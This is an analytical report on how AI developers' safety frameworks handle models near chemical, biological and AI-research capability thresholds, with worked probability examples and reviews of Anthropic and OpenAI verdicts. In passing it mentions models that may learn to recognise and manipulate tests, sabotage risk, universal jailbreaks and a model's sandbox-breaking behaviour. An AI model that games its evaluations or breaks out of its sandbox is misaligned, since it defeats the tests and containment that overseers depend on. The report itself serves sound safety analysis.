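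A provisional measure should do little harm while it lasts. Suppose the false alarm in the numerical example causes a loss of 1 unit because the cautious action lasts a year. One month of caution then causes a loss of about 0.08 units if the case is harmless. If the harm from a dangerous case builds up evenly over the year, a month without caution causes a loss of about 1.7 units. The ratio of these losses is still 20 to 1, so during a month of testing the decision-maker should carry on as usual if the probability that the case is dangerous is below 4.8%, and be cautious if it is higher.

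But if the full harm of 20 units could occur within that month, caution is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.4%, so the decision-maker should be cautious with every case she thinks worth testing. Evidence far too weak to justify a permanent precaution can justify a short, minor one.

The measure also has to be reversible. A farmer can release a quarantined herd but cannot bring back a slaughtered one. Doing nothing can be irreversible too, for instance if it lets an infection spread to other farms. A measure that is formally reversible may not be reversible in practice. For example, a company under a six-month "temporary" ban may have lost its staff and customers by the time the ban ends.

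An end date stops a short precaution from dragging on, like the ferry investigation that never ends, and causing as much loss as a permanent one. Allowing things to carry on as usual "for now" can do more damage than a precaution. If a case has a 10% chance of being above the limit, a year of carrying on has an expected loss of 2 units, compared with 0.9 for a year of caution.

The decision-maker should also say beforehand what will happen if the evidence is still inconclusive on the end date. If the precaution automatically lapses or continues, anyone who prefers that outcome has a reason to delay the test. Ending the precaution therefore needs its own burden of proof, based on how much harm each kind of error would do. In the example, the precaution should continue if the probability is still above 4.8%, with a new end date and a named person responsible for the next review.

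Finally, the decision-maker should name a test that could settle the case and the result that would settle it. In the troponin procedure, European guidelines recommend a further blood test three hours after arrival for patients in the observe group, but *Novel Criteria for the Observe-Zone of the ESC 0/1h-hs-cTnT Algorithm* (2021) points out that they endorse no specific cut-off for it. *Resolving the observe zone* describes the evidence on such later tests as sparse. Without an agreed cut-off, two doctors could disagree about whether the same third reading should end the observation.

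A provisional measure fails if nobody returns to the question. The person who ordered it may change jobs, the promised test may prove difficult, or those who benefit from the default may see no reason to raise it. The default then becomes the final decision, although nobody has judged whether the case is above or below the limit. Outsiders may not notice, because an abandoned review looks much like one still under way. Publishing the end date, the test and the name of the person responsible would at least let them see when a review is overdue.

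## How AI safety frameworks treat a model near a capability limit

AI companies have written safety frameworks for their own models. Each framework lists capability thresholds and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. The frameworks differ in the burden of proof they set, meaning what a company must do when it can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold.

### What the developer has to show

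Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had to show that a model was well below a threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed. The case for "below" had four parts:

1. Identify the most likely and most harmful ways of misusing the model, and argue convincingly that no other serious danger remains untested.
2. Run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and check that a low score doesn't come from a fault in the test.
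3. Show that researchers can't get useful results from the model even when they try as hard as a realistic attacker would, using a version without safety training.
4. Estimate informally whether further training or better techniques would raise the results before the next round of tests.

Anthropic expected this rule to apply to some models that were not dangerous. It warned in a footnote that it might be unable for a long time to rule out the risk from models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

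The first version of the policy, from 2023, also required tests to leave a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the threshold. The buffer was measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. A sixfold buffer leaves room to spare if the company tests again after every fourfold increase, as the 2025 version required. But Anthropic dropped the buffer in 2024 because the science of testing couldn't support confident predictions of how large it should be.

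Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, no longer has the general rule that a model counts as above the threshold unless the company can show otherwise. For automated AI research, a model meets the threshold if Anthropic determines that it does. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the burden of proof falls on the developer, who "should make a strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. This argument can rely on safeguards as well as on the model's limits. This standard is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone.

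One threshold in the new version still applies when capabilities are uncertain. It covers AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and takes effect once it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tests models in two stages. Automated tests have "indicator" thresholds, which are scores chosen beforehand that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Slower investigations, such as probing by human experts or laboratory studies, can then check that finding. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and judges whether the model has reached the capability threshold.

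The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level. The company sets it so that a model triggers the alert if it might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The gap between the two levels allows for growth in capability between tests, while the safety margin in the numerical example allows only for the expert's error.

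The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached, and must judge the risks acceptable before they go ahead. They must include a safety margin in case tests understate the model's abilities, the model later improves, or safeguards work less well than expected. Signatories decide how large the margin should be.

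| Framework | What someone has to show | Early warning or margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The model is far enough below, or it counts as above | An earlier checkpoint and informal forecasts |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated research: the threshold is met. After a crossing: harm is unlikely | Expected progress can count as well as observed progress |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether the model has crossed, in the advisory group's judgement | Indicator scores on automated tests |
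| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Whether the model has reached the critical level | Alert thresholds below the critical level |
| EU Code, 2025 | The risk is acceptable | A safety margin of unspecified size |

None of these texts gives a probability at which the company must act. Terms such as "sufficiently far", "strong argument" and "acceptable" leave the cut-off to the people who apply them, so two companies with the same evidence could reach different verdicts under the same rule. The burden of proof still affects the verdict. If specialists put the chance that a model has crossed the limit at 20%, a company that has to rule out a crossing can't do so, while one that has to establish a crossing would probably conclude that the model is still below the limit.

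### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

Completing a difficult task shows that a model can do it, unless the model had already seen the answer. If the model fails, the evaluators may have prompted it badly, allowed too few attempts or given it too little computing power. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's full ability.

In a 2024 review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reported that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or letting it make several attempts and keep the best one. The company thought the risk of having seriously understated its models' abilities was low, but the omissions show how easily gaps in testing can produce a low score.

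Someone may also find a better technique after the tests. The 2025 policy therefore required a margin for methods that a moderately resourced group could apply to a stolen or customised model in the following months. More recently, there is also concern that models may learn to recognise and manipulate tests. Anthropic gives this as one reason it can't guarantee that it will always be able to make the case for safety.

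To see how much elicitation matters, suppose that before testing there is a 30% chance that a model is above the threshold, and that a model below the threshold passes the test 5% of the time. The table shows the chance that the model is above the threshold given each test result.

| Chance that the test reveals a real ability | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 15% |
| 80% | 87% | 8% |
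| 95% | 89% | 2% |

Better elicitation makes a failed test much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, but it hardly changes the evidence from a pass. In the numerical example, the test would have to detect the ability in at least 89% of the models that have it before a failure could bring the probability that a model has the ability below the 4.8% cut-off. Running several tests helps less than it seems to, because evaluators who prompt the model badly in one test may do the same in the next.

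### Why one missing step may seem enough

For weapons thresholds, it can be easier to show that a model has not crossed one than to show that it has. These thresholds describe an end result, but evaluators can test only separate steps towards it. They need evidence about every step to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, but they can rule that out by finding one step it can't help with.

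Suppose an attack has eight necessary steps and specialists are 95% sure, for each one, that the model provides enough help. If their doubts about the steps are independent, the chance that it helps enough with all eight is 66%. If they are 95% sure about seven steps and 50% sure about the eighth, the chance falls to 35%. The figures would be higher if the doubts were linked, for instance because every step needs the same general skill.

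A missing step is a good reason for "not crossed", but specialists have to show that it is missing. In the example with seven steps at 95%, the overall chance falls below 4.8% only if they are at least 93% sure that the model can't help enough with the eighth. The claim that no test has shown this ability is much weaker, because the tests may have failed to bring it out. An attacker might also get help with the missing step by hiring someone or using other software.

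Both arguments about evidence can be right, because they concern different gaps. Poor elicitation can make a model score below its real skill, so failures are hard to interpret. Passes are also hard to interpret, because a model may do well on every available test and still be of little use to someone building a weapon. A company that demands proof of the whole attack before it judges a model "above" the limit, but accepts "below" whenever one step is undemonstrated, resolves the doubt in favour of release in both cases.

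### The "zone of ambiguity"

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company remained very unsure whether they had crossed it. It called this the "zone of ambiguity" and used biology as its example. Its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

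Tests can become less useful as models approach a threshold, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose models above the threshold pass a quick biology test 99% of the time and models just below it pass 80% of the time. A failure would lower the chance that a model is above the threshold from 30% to 2%, but most models now pass, and a pass raises the chance only to 35%. The test was good at ruling out weaker models, but it gives little information about the stronger ones that now matter.

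Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so the results may not show whether a company's current model has crossed the capability limit.

Anthropic originally hoped that evidence of a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too, but the uncertainty defeated this purpose. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but found that its internal doubts made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. In the numerical example, a 20% chance of a crossing is far more than the decision-maker needs to justify her own caution, but it is unlikely to persuade a competitor who doubts the danger or a government that wants proof before it imposes costs on an industry.

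Anthropic made this admission while explaining why it was replacing its earlier commitments, so it had an interest in stressing how hard they were to apply. It also cited a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation, and safeguards at higher levels that no company could achieve alone. Clearer test results might not have led to wider action in that climate. Still, the company applied the stricter safeguards in 2025 without knowing whether it had to, which supports its claim that the uncertainty was real.

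Anthropic could take precautions while still in doubt then because those safeguards were relatively manageable. More demanding safeguards could make false alarms much more harmful and so raise the cut-off, which means the company would need stronger evidence before it acted.

### How Anthropic reworded its thresholds

Anthropic changed the wording of two thresholds between February and July 2026. One, called CB-2, covers novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 covers known ones). The other covers AI systems that automate AI research.

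| Date | Threshold | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Automated research | Doubling the pace of AI progress counts, doubling researchers' productivity does not | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| May | Novel weapons (CB-2) | "Significantly help" became "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | To follow the danger of concern more closely |
| July | Automated research | The pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much | To capture the start of self-reinforcing progress |

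CB-2 now depends on whether a well-resourced team could use a model, instead of recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, to do everything from designing a weapon to spreading it. The weapons covered are those that could cause harm comparable to or worse than COVID-19. Anthropic describes such a team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes.

This wording is more specific about who receives the help and what the model has to replace, and it seems harder to satisfy. A model might "significantly help" such a team by halving the time it needs, without substituting for the specialist the team depends on.

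The Next Web points out in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic, in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, accepted that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. The report has a separate section on each of the two changed thresholds, so the company did not conceal the changes. But the new wording may have changed the conclusion, since Anthropic's description of its models is close to the old wording.

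The reworded threshold affects Anthropic's own plans less than it affects the company's recommendation for the industry. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to help policymakers detect the most worrying threats. It recommends a far stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model. A verdict of "not crossed" therefore mainly weakens the case for that industry-wide standard.

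The threshold for automated research has changed more often. In 2025 there were two, the lower of which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest model had not reached this level, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and depended on "more subjective" assessments than it wanted. It had already committed to publishing sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it judged that they had reached the threshold.

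Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its whole policy. The current version has no threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. The remaining research threshold is met only if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. The sabotage threshold serves part of the lower threshold's purpose, since it also requires an argument that AI systems won't pursue dangerous goals.

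"Dramatic acceleration" means making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, the threshold is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power. The April clarification therefore ruled out an easier threshold, under which doubling productivity would have been enough.

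The July revision also covered the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress used to run at 10 points a year on some scale, but new ideas have become harder to find and it would now run at only 5 without AI. If AI brings it back to 10, AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would otherwise be, but progress is no faster than before and the trend may simply continue. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the threshold is meant to capture the beginning of dramatic self-improvement. Progress would have to reach 20 points a year to meet the threshold.

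This reason is sound if runaway acceleration is the danger. Even at a steady pace, dependence on AI systems that few people understand could grow unnoticed, but the separate threshold for sabotage may cover some of that risk. The direction of the changes is more concerning. In April, May and July, Anthropic adopted wording that was harder to satisfy than the earlier wording or a plausible reading of it, while its models were approaching the thresholds. The company could answer much of this criticism by publishing its verdicts under both the old and new wording for at least one reporting period.

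The tighter wording still allowed a verdict of "crossed". The policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed, and automation only has to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on expected future models. He explains that counting expectations is useful because the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time a benchmark shows it. But outsiders can't check a forecast as easily as a measurement.

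Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes a company filing from early November saying that Anthropic was considering a further revision to keep humans in charge of developing its most advanced models. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, although he recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

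The waiting period applies to every new frontier model, so nobody has to decide whether a particular one has crossed a threshold. This approach only works for precautions that are not too burdensome to apply to every model. Two weeks may also be too short to find a danger, since even months of testing could leave the question unresolved.

### Warning levels below the threshold

A company could also set intermediate levels that trigger some safeguards before a model reaches the main threshold. Anthropic accepts that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards "may be sensible" for automated research, but has not added any.

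Anthropic's 2025 policy used a checkpoint, the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that couldn't do these tasks could hardly do a researcher's whole job, so Anthropic considered not reaching the checkpoint enough to rule out both research thresholds. Once a model reached it, the company would aim to have stronger security in place or nearly in place, publish an update and begin testing for the research thresholds.

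The checkpoint was useful because it was easier to test than the threshold and a model would reach it first. But once models pass a checkpoint, it can no longer show that they are below the threshold. A company then needs a harder checkpoint, and by early 2026 Anthropic was relying increasingly on subjective judgement.

For weapons, a company could choose levels that match the steps of an attack. It might measure how much faster a team completes a harmless version of one step with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct the model's instructions. For example, it could commit to closer monitoring if the model halves the time for one difficult step, and to full safeguards if it does so for three. Evidence about a single step would lead to more protection, even if another step was missing. Outsiders could also see which result triggered which safeguard.

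Such levels would still require judgement. Someone has to choose steps that hold attackers back, and a model that speeds up three easy steps may matter less than one that solves the hardest step. Trials with people may again take longer than the time between models, while fast automated tests can become too easy. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations of automated research no longer detect improvements. Each new level also has borderline cases, as the edges of an uncertainty band do.

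The value of warning levels also depends on the existing rule and whether they add to it or replace it. Under the 2025 rule, a model near the threshold already received the full safeguards if Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Adding weaker safeguards at an earlier level would have given more notice, but replacing the rule with them would have reduced protection. Warning levels would be more useful under a rule that requires a finding that the model is above the threshold, because partial evidence might otherwise trigger no required action.

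### Estimating the risk directly

A company could instead estimate the probability of serious harm and compare it with the highest probability it is willing to accept. Whether a model's help is "significant" would then matter less than how much it changes that probability. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use these risk limits to help set capability thresholds, but that they base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds because the risk estimates are too unreliable. They think risk limits should guide decisions more directly if the estimates improve.

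In 2026, researchers proposed using Bayesian networks to estimate cyber risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. One part might represent a model's skill at finding security flaws, another how many attackers would use it, and another how well defenders would respond. Researchers can then use the network to calculate how much a new test result should change the estimated risk.

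Suppose the chance of a serious attack within a year is 2% if a model lacks a dangerous skill and 6% if it has the skill. The chance that the model has the skill is 15% if it fails a test for the skill and 84% if it passes, as in the first row of the elicitation table. The last column shows the results if the 6% should have been 20%.

| Test result | Yearly risk if the skill raises it to 6% | Yearly risk if the skill raises it to 20% |
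|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| Pass | 5.4% | 17% |

The estimate depends heavily on how attackers and defenders would behave, which the test did not measure. If specialists guess at that behaviour, a precise-looking result can hide most of the uncertainty. But the calculation also shows where the specialists disagree.

The company can use the same numbers to convert a limit on risk into a limit on the probability that the model has the skill. Suppose it will accept an increase of at most one percentage point in the yearly chance of an attack. If the skill raises that chance from 2% to 6%, the company can accept up to a 25% probability that the model has it. If the skill raises the chance to 20%, the highest acceptable probability is about 6%. If the model passes the test, the probability that it has the skill is 84%, and specialists who disagree about the attackers would still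 agree to add safeguards. If it fails, the probability is 15%, and they would reach opposite decisions. Better evidence about who would use the model might then help more than another test of it.

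## Borderline verdicts on chemical and biological weapons capability

Anthropic and OpenAI have released several models without being able to confirm or rule out that the models could provide dangerous help with chemical or biological weapons. The table lists five of these decisions. CB-1 is Anthropic's threshold for models that can help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 is its threshold for models that can replace scarce experts in making novel ones.

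| Date | Model | Company's verdict | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Could not rule out significant help for amateurs | Applied stronger safeguards provisionally |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | "High", as a precaution | Applied the safeguards for "High" |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Past CB-1 by default, short of CB-2 | Put wider biology filters on the public version |
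| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Past CB-1 by default, short of CB-2 | Kept the wider filters |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Short of CB-2 | Kept biology filters that block fewer requests |

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had judged its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold for amateurs. It could not say the same of Claude Opus 4, which did clearly better on some of the tasks that stand in for parts of weapons work. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. The company released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger safeguards while still evaluating whether the model needed them.

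Anthropic decided early, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to apply safeguards to its next leading model whether or not tests showed they were needed, partly to gain practice with them. A company that began building safeguards only after an unclear test result would have to delay the model or release it unprotected.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan conversations as they happen and block harmful content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid people to report "universal jailbreaks", ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its protections. It introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Trusted organisations could apply for exemptions from some of the blocking.

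Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Claude Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It does not appear to have published a final verdict. It applied the same protections to later models, and in June 2026 it still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a much more capable model had crossed the equivalent threshold.

The announcement set no end date and named no test result that would settle the matter, so this provisional measure lacked two of the features that stop such measures from continuing indefinitely. Its continuation probably did little harm, since each more capable model strengthened the case for keeping the safeguards. It would have been more worrying if the default had been to go without them.

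### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI faced a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI defined "High" capability in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met this definition, but it treated the system as "High" and applied the corresponding safeguards.

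The two companies acted in much the same way, although their frameworks set different burdens of proof. OpenAI's "High" rating could mislead someone who saw only the rating, because it would normally suggest that the company had found the capability.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct evidence about amateurs comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of biology laboratory tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

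These percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, too few to show much. By a standard calculation, the ratio between the two completion rates could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.8. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

Hong and colleagues therefore also analysed the individual tasks, which many more people completed. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The lower end would mean that AI made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, and the upper end that it made them more than two and a half times as likely. Because the interval includes 1, the result is compatible with AI giving no help, as well as with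 substantial help.

Some of these values are more plausible than others. The table models the uncertainty as a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, which closely matches the published interval.

| What would count as significant help | Chance that the mid-2025 models gave it |
|---|---|
| Any improvement | 85% |
| 1.5 times the success rate | 41% |
| Twice the success rate | 13% |
| Three times the success rate | 0.9% |

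With the 4.8% cut-off from the numerical example, the trial rules out a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling. "No significant effect" and "probably some benefit" can both be correct descriptions of this result. What a company should do depends on how much help it considers significant.

The result is also weak evidence about newer models. If the mid-2025 models had clearly helped novices, it would have been reasonable to expect at least as much help from their more capable successors, but a failure to find help from an older model does not limit what a newer one can do. More users may also learn how to get good answers from the models. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

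Because the participants were novices, the trial bears on CB-1 and not on CB-2.

### Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model to a small number of vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5 and, with extra filters, to the public as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on its pre-release tests, treats the model as past the CB-1 threshold "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". The test results gave no reason to depart from that default. For example, the model scored 0.56 on a set of virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.22.

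CB-2 was harder to judge. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold but called the judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It placed the model near the threshold and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

The strongest sign that the model might have crossed the threshold came from an exercise in protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using AI and had 16 hours to produce a plan. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed all the specialist teams. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

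Six teams are too few to measure the difference between specialists and non-specialists. If the two kinds of team had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places 20% of the time by chance. Every team also used the model, so the exercise couldn't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The result suggests that the model narrows the gap, but is much weaker evidence that the model eliminates it.

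Other tests also suggested that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. In a prediction task on harmless viruses used in gene therapy, it kept performing well when given potentially misleading data, which had impaired earlier models' performance. Several of the experts who probed the model said it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

The main evidence against a crossing was that the model seldom produced ideas that reviewers considered new and had poor strategic judgement. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued with it anyway. In a separate trial, five teams of three people tried to develop a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists who used the model did considerably better than three who had only the internet, but Anthropic found that the model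 was weak at exploratory work there too.

Anthropic could not test whether any of the biological designs would work. It also gave less weight to impressive test results because AI models tend to do worse in real settings than on well-defined tasks. The adjustment is reasonable, but its size is a matter of judgement, and it counted towards the verdict of "below".

Anthropic resolved its doubts about Mythos 5 in opposite directions for the two thresholds. It treats the model as above the CB-1 threshold unless there is compelling evidence that it isn't. It was unsure about CB-2 and concluded that the model was below. Under the company's 2025 policy, a model near a threshold could hardly have qualified as well below it, so the same evidence would probably have led to the opposite classification.

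Anthropic's precautions did not depend on the classification. It added filters to Fable 5 that blocked advanced biology research as well as weapons work, and began a programme to give vetted researchers access to the unfiltered model. This in effect created a level of protection between the two thresholds, like the intermediate levels a framework could define in advance. Anthropic judged the remaining risk from novel weapons to be low, though higher than for any previous model. It accepted that a well-resourced state might have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered capabilities, for instance by stealing the model.

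### Claude Mythos 5.1 and its small panels

Anthropic reached the same two verdicts on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Three chemistry experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a score of 3, and the third gave it 0. The biology experts gave a median score of 2.

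With scores of 3, 3 and 0, the panel's median is 3 and its average is 2. The choice between these two standard summaries therefore determines whether the model is rated as a consultant or as something that fills gaps and saves time. The 0 might reflect a different style of questioning, a different speciality or a stricter reading of the scale, but three ratings aren't enough to tell which.

No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the score closest to what CB-2 describes. But if one in five suitable experts would give a model that score, a panel of three would have a 51% chance of including none of them, and a panel of nine a 13% chance. The absence of top scores is some evidence that a model is below CB-2, but panels this small could easily miss a minority of experts who would find a better way to use it.

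Anthropic also repeated the crop exercise with two specialist teams and three others. This time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. In June the non-specialists had done better, while Anthropic considered the newer model modestly more capable. With so few teams, chance could easily explain the reversal, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

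Anthropic considered two weaknesses disqualifying in June and four in September. The new ones were a tendency to misstate the findings of published research and a failure to give protocols and plans the right level of detail. Unlike Mythos 5, which sometimes invented citations, Mythos 5.1 almost never did, but its subtler mistakes took expertise to notice. Any one of these weaknesses might keep a model from replacing a world-leading specialist, so the longer list strengthens the verdict if all four are real limits.

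The experts may share an error that a larger panel would not remove. They mostly tested an earlier version of the model, from which Anthropic had removed the training to refuse harmful requests, and the company suspects that this version had more pronounced weaknesses in judgement. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model but said that the problem modestly reduced its confidence.

Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 had probably not crossed CB-2, but criticised the verdict for depending heavily on subjective assessments by what may have been fewer than ten experts. Other organisations had helped to run some of the tests, but Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the overall verdict or the unpublished evidence behind it, although it had for automated AI research. The reviewers wanted more experts, new automated tests and an independent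 judgement.

They also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the human participants had received 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. This probably had little effect on the verdict, because Mythos 5.1 had already matched the best human participants on that test and Anthropic based its conclusion on the weaknesses that experts found. An independent assessment would address more of the doubt, especially if the assessors used a different version of the model and their own methods.

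### Claude Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again concluded that its model had not reached CB-2. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision and quotes the main evidence from the new system card. Teams worked on two new problems. On one, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, and on the other, about rare earths, 14 of 16 said so. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

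The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for the plans that teams produced with Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model. The average in June had been 72.5 days, but the tasks were different, so the lower figures don't mean that the models had become less useful. Changing the task may be necessary once an exercise becomes too easy or familiar, but it makes gradual progress towards a threshold harder to see.

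thezvi complains that Anthropic has not explained which higher number would have changed its verdict. In the June and September cards, Anthropic did set marks in advance for its automated tests, and the models passed many of them without crossing CB-2. It set no comparable marks for the expert ratings and team exercises, which mattered more. A company could say, for example, that it will treat a model as past the threshold if two independent experts give it the top score, or if outside graders consider a non-specialist team's plan feasible from start to finish. Such a rule would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would prevent a long series of small improvements from each seeming too small to matter.

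### What the safeguards achieved and cost

The precautions allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to release these models without first answering questions that the evidence could not settle. This was sensible, because failing to notice that a model had crossed a capability threshold could be much worse than adding an unnecessary filter. The practice also improved the protections. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, for instance, Anthropic used paid jailbreak hunters and other testers to find a small number of potentially effective attacks, then fixed the weaknesses those attacks exposed.

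It is much harder to say whether the safeguards prevented any harm. Few people are likely to attempt an attack with these weapons, so the absence of one would be unsurprising even without filters. Tests of the filters show how difficult they are to get past, but not how many dangerous users tried and gave up. Filters on one company's models also don't prevent misuse of another company's.

The drawbacks are easier to see. Anthropic expected the original classifiers to block some legitimate requests and to need a moderate amount of extra computing power. The wider filters on Fable 5 affected many more people. Anthropic had favoured broad coverage over precision so that it could release the model sooner. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, describes the range of biology questions that triggered the filters as "sometimes comically" broad. People who asked such questions through Anthropic's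 apps still got an answer, but from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic loosened the filters within two months, cutting biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The November version blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than the September one but still blocks most biology research tasks (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). If the September version blocked about as often as Fable 5 did after the August change, the November version blocks only about 9 requests for every 100 blocked at the June launch.

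A filter may block fewer requests because it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or only because it has become more lenient. Suppose a filter stops 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and its scores for each kind follow normal curves of equal width. Raising the cut-off until the filter stops only 1.5% of harmless requests, an 85% reduction, would also lower the share of harmful requests it stops to about 78%. A filter that was better at telling them apart could make the same reduction and still stop 95% of harmful requests. Anthropic says that the November safeguards are as robust as the previous ones, which would mean that the filter improved. Outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests each version misses to check this.

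Vetted access reduces the burden on some researchers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for the less restricted model. A large institute can probably pass the vetting more easily than a student or a small laboratory, so the remaining burden may fall mostly on people with few other resources.

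The safeguards also weaken the incentive to find out whether they are needed. Anthropic says that it may analyse a threshold in less detail once the relevant protections are in place, because its assessment of the overall risk then depends less on whether the model has crossed that threshold. This is a reasonable use of its time, but governments and other developers may need the answer to decide on their own precautions, and Anthropic is best placed to provide it.

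## Borderline verdicts on automated AI research and cyber attack

Anthropic's verdicts on novel weapons depended on small panels of experts. In February 2026, it relied mainly on 16 of its own staff to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The threshold at the time was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached it.

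### Tests that could no longer rule out a crossing

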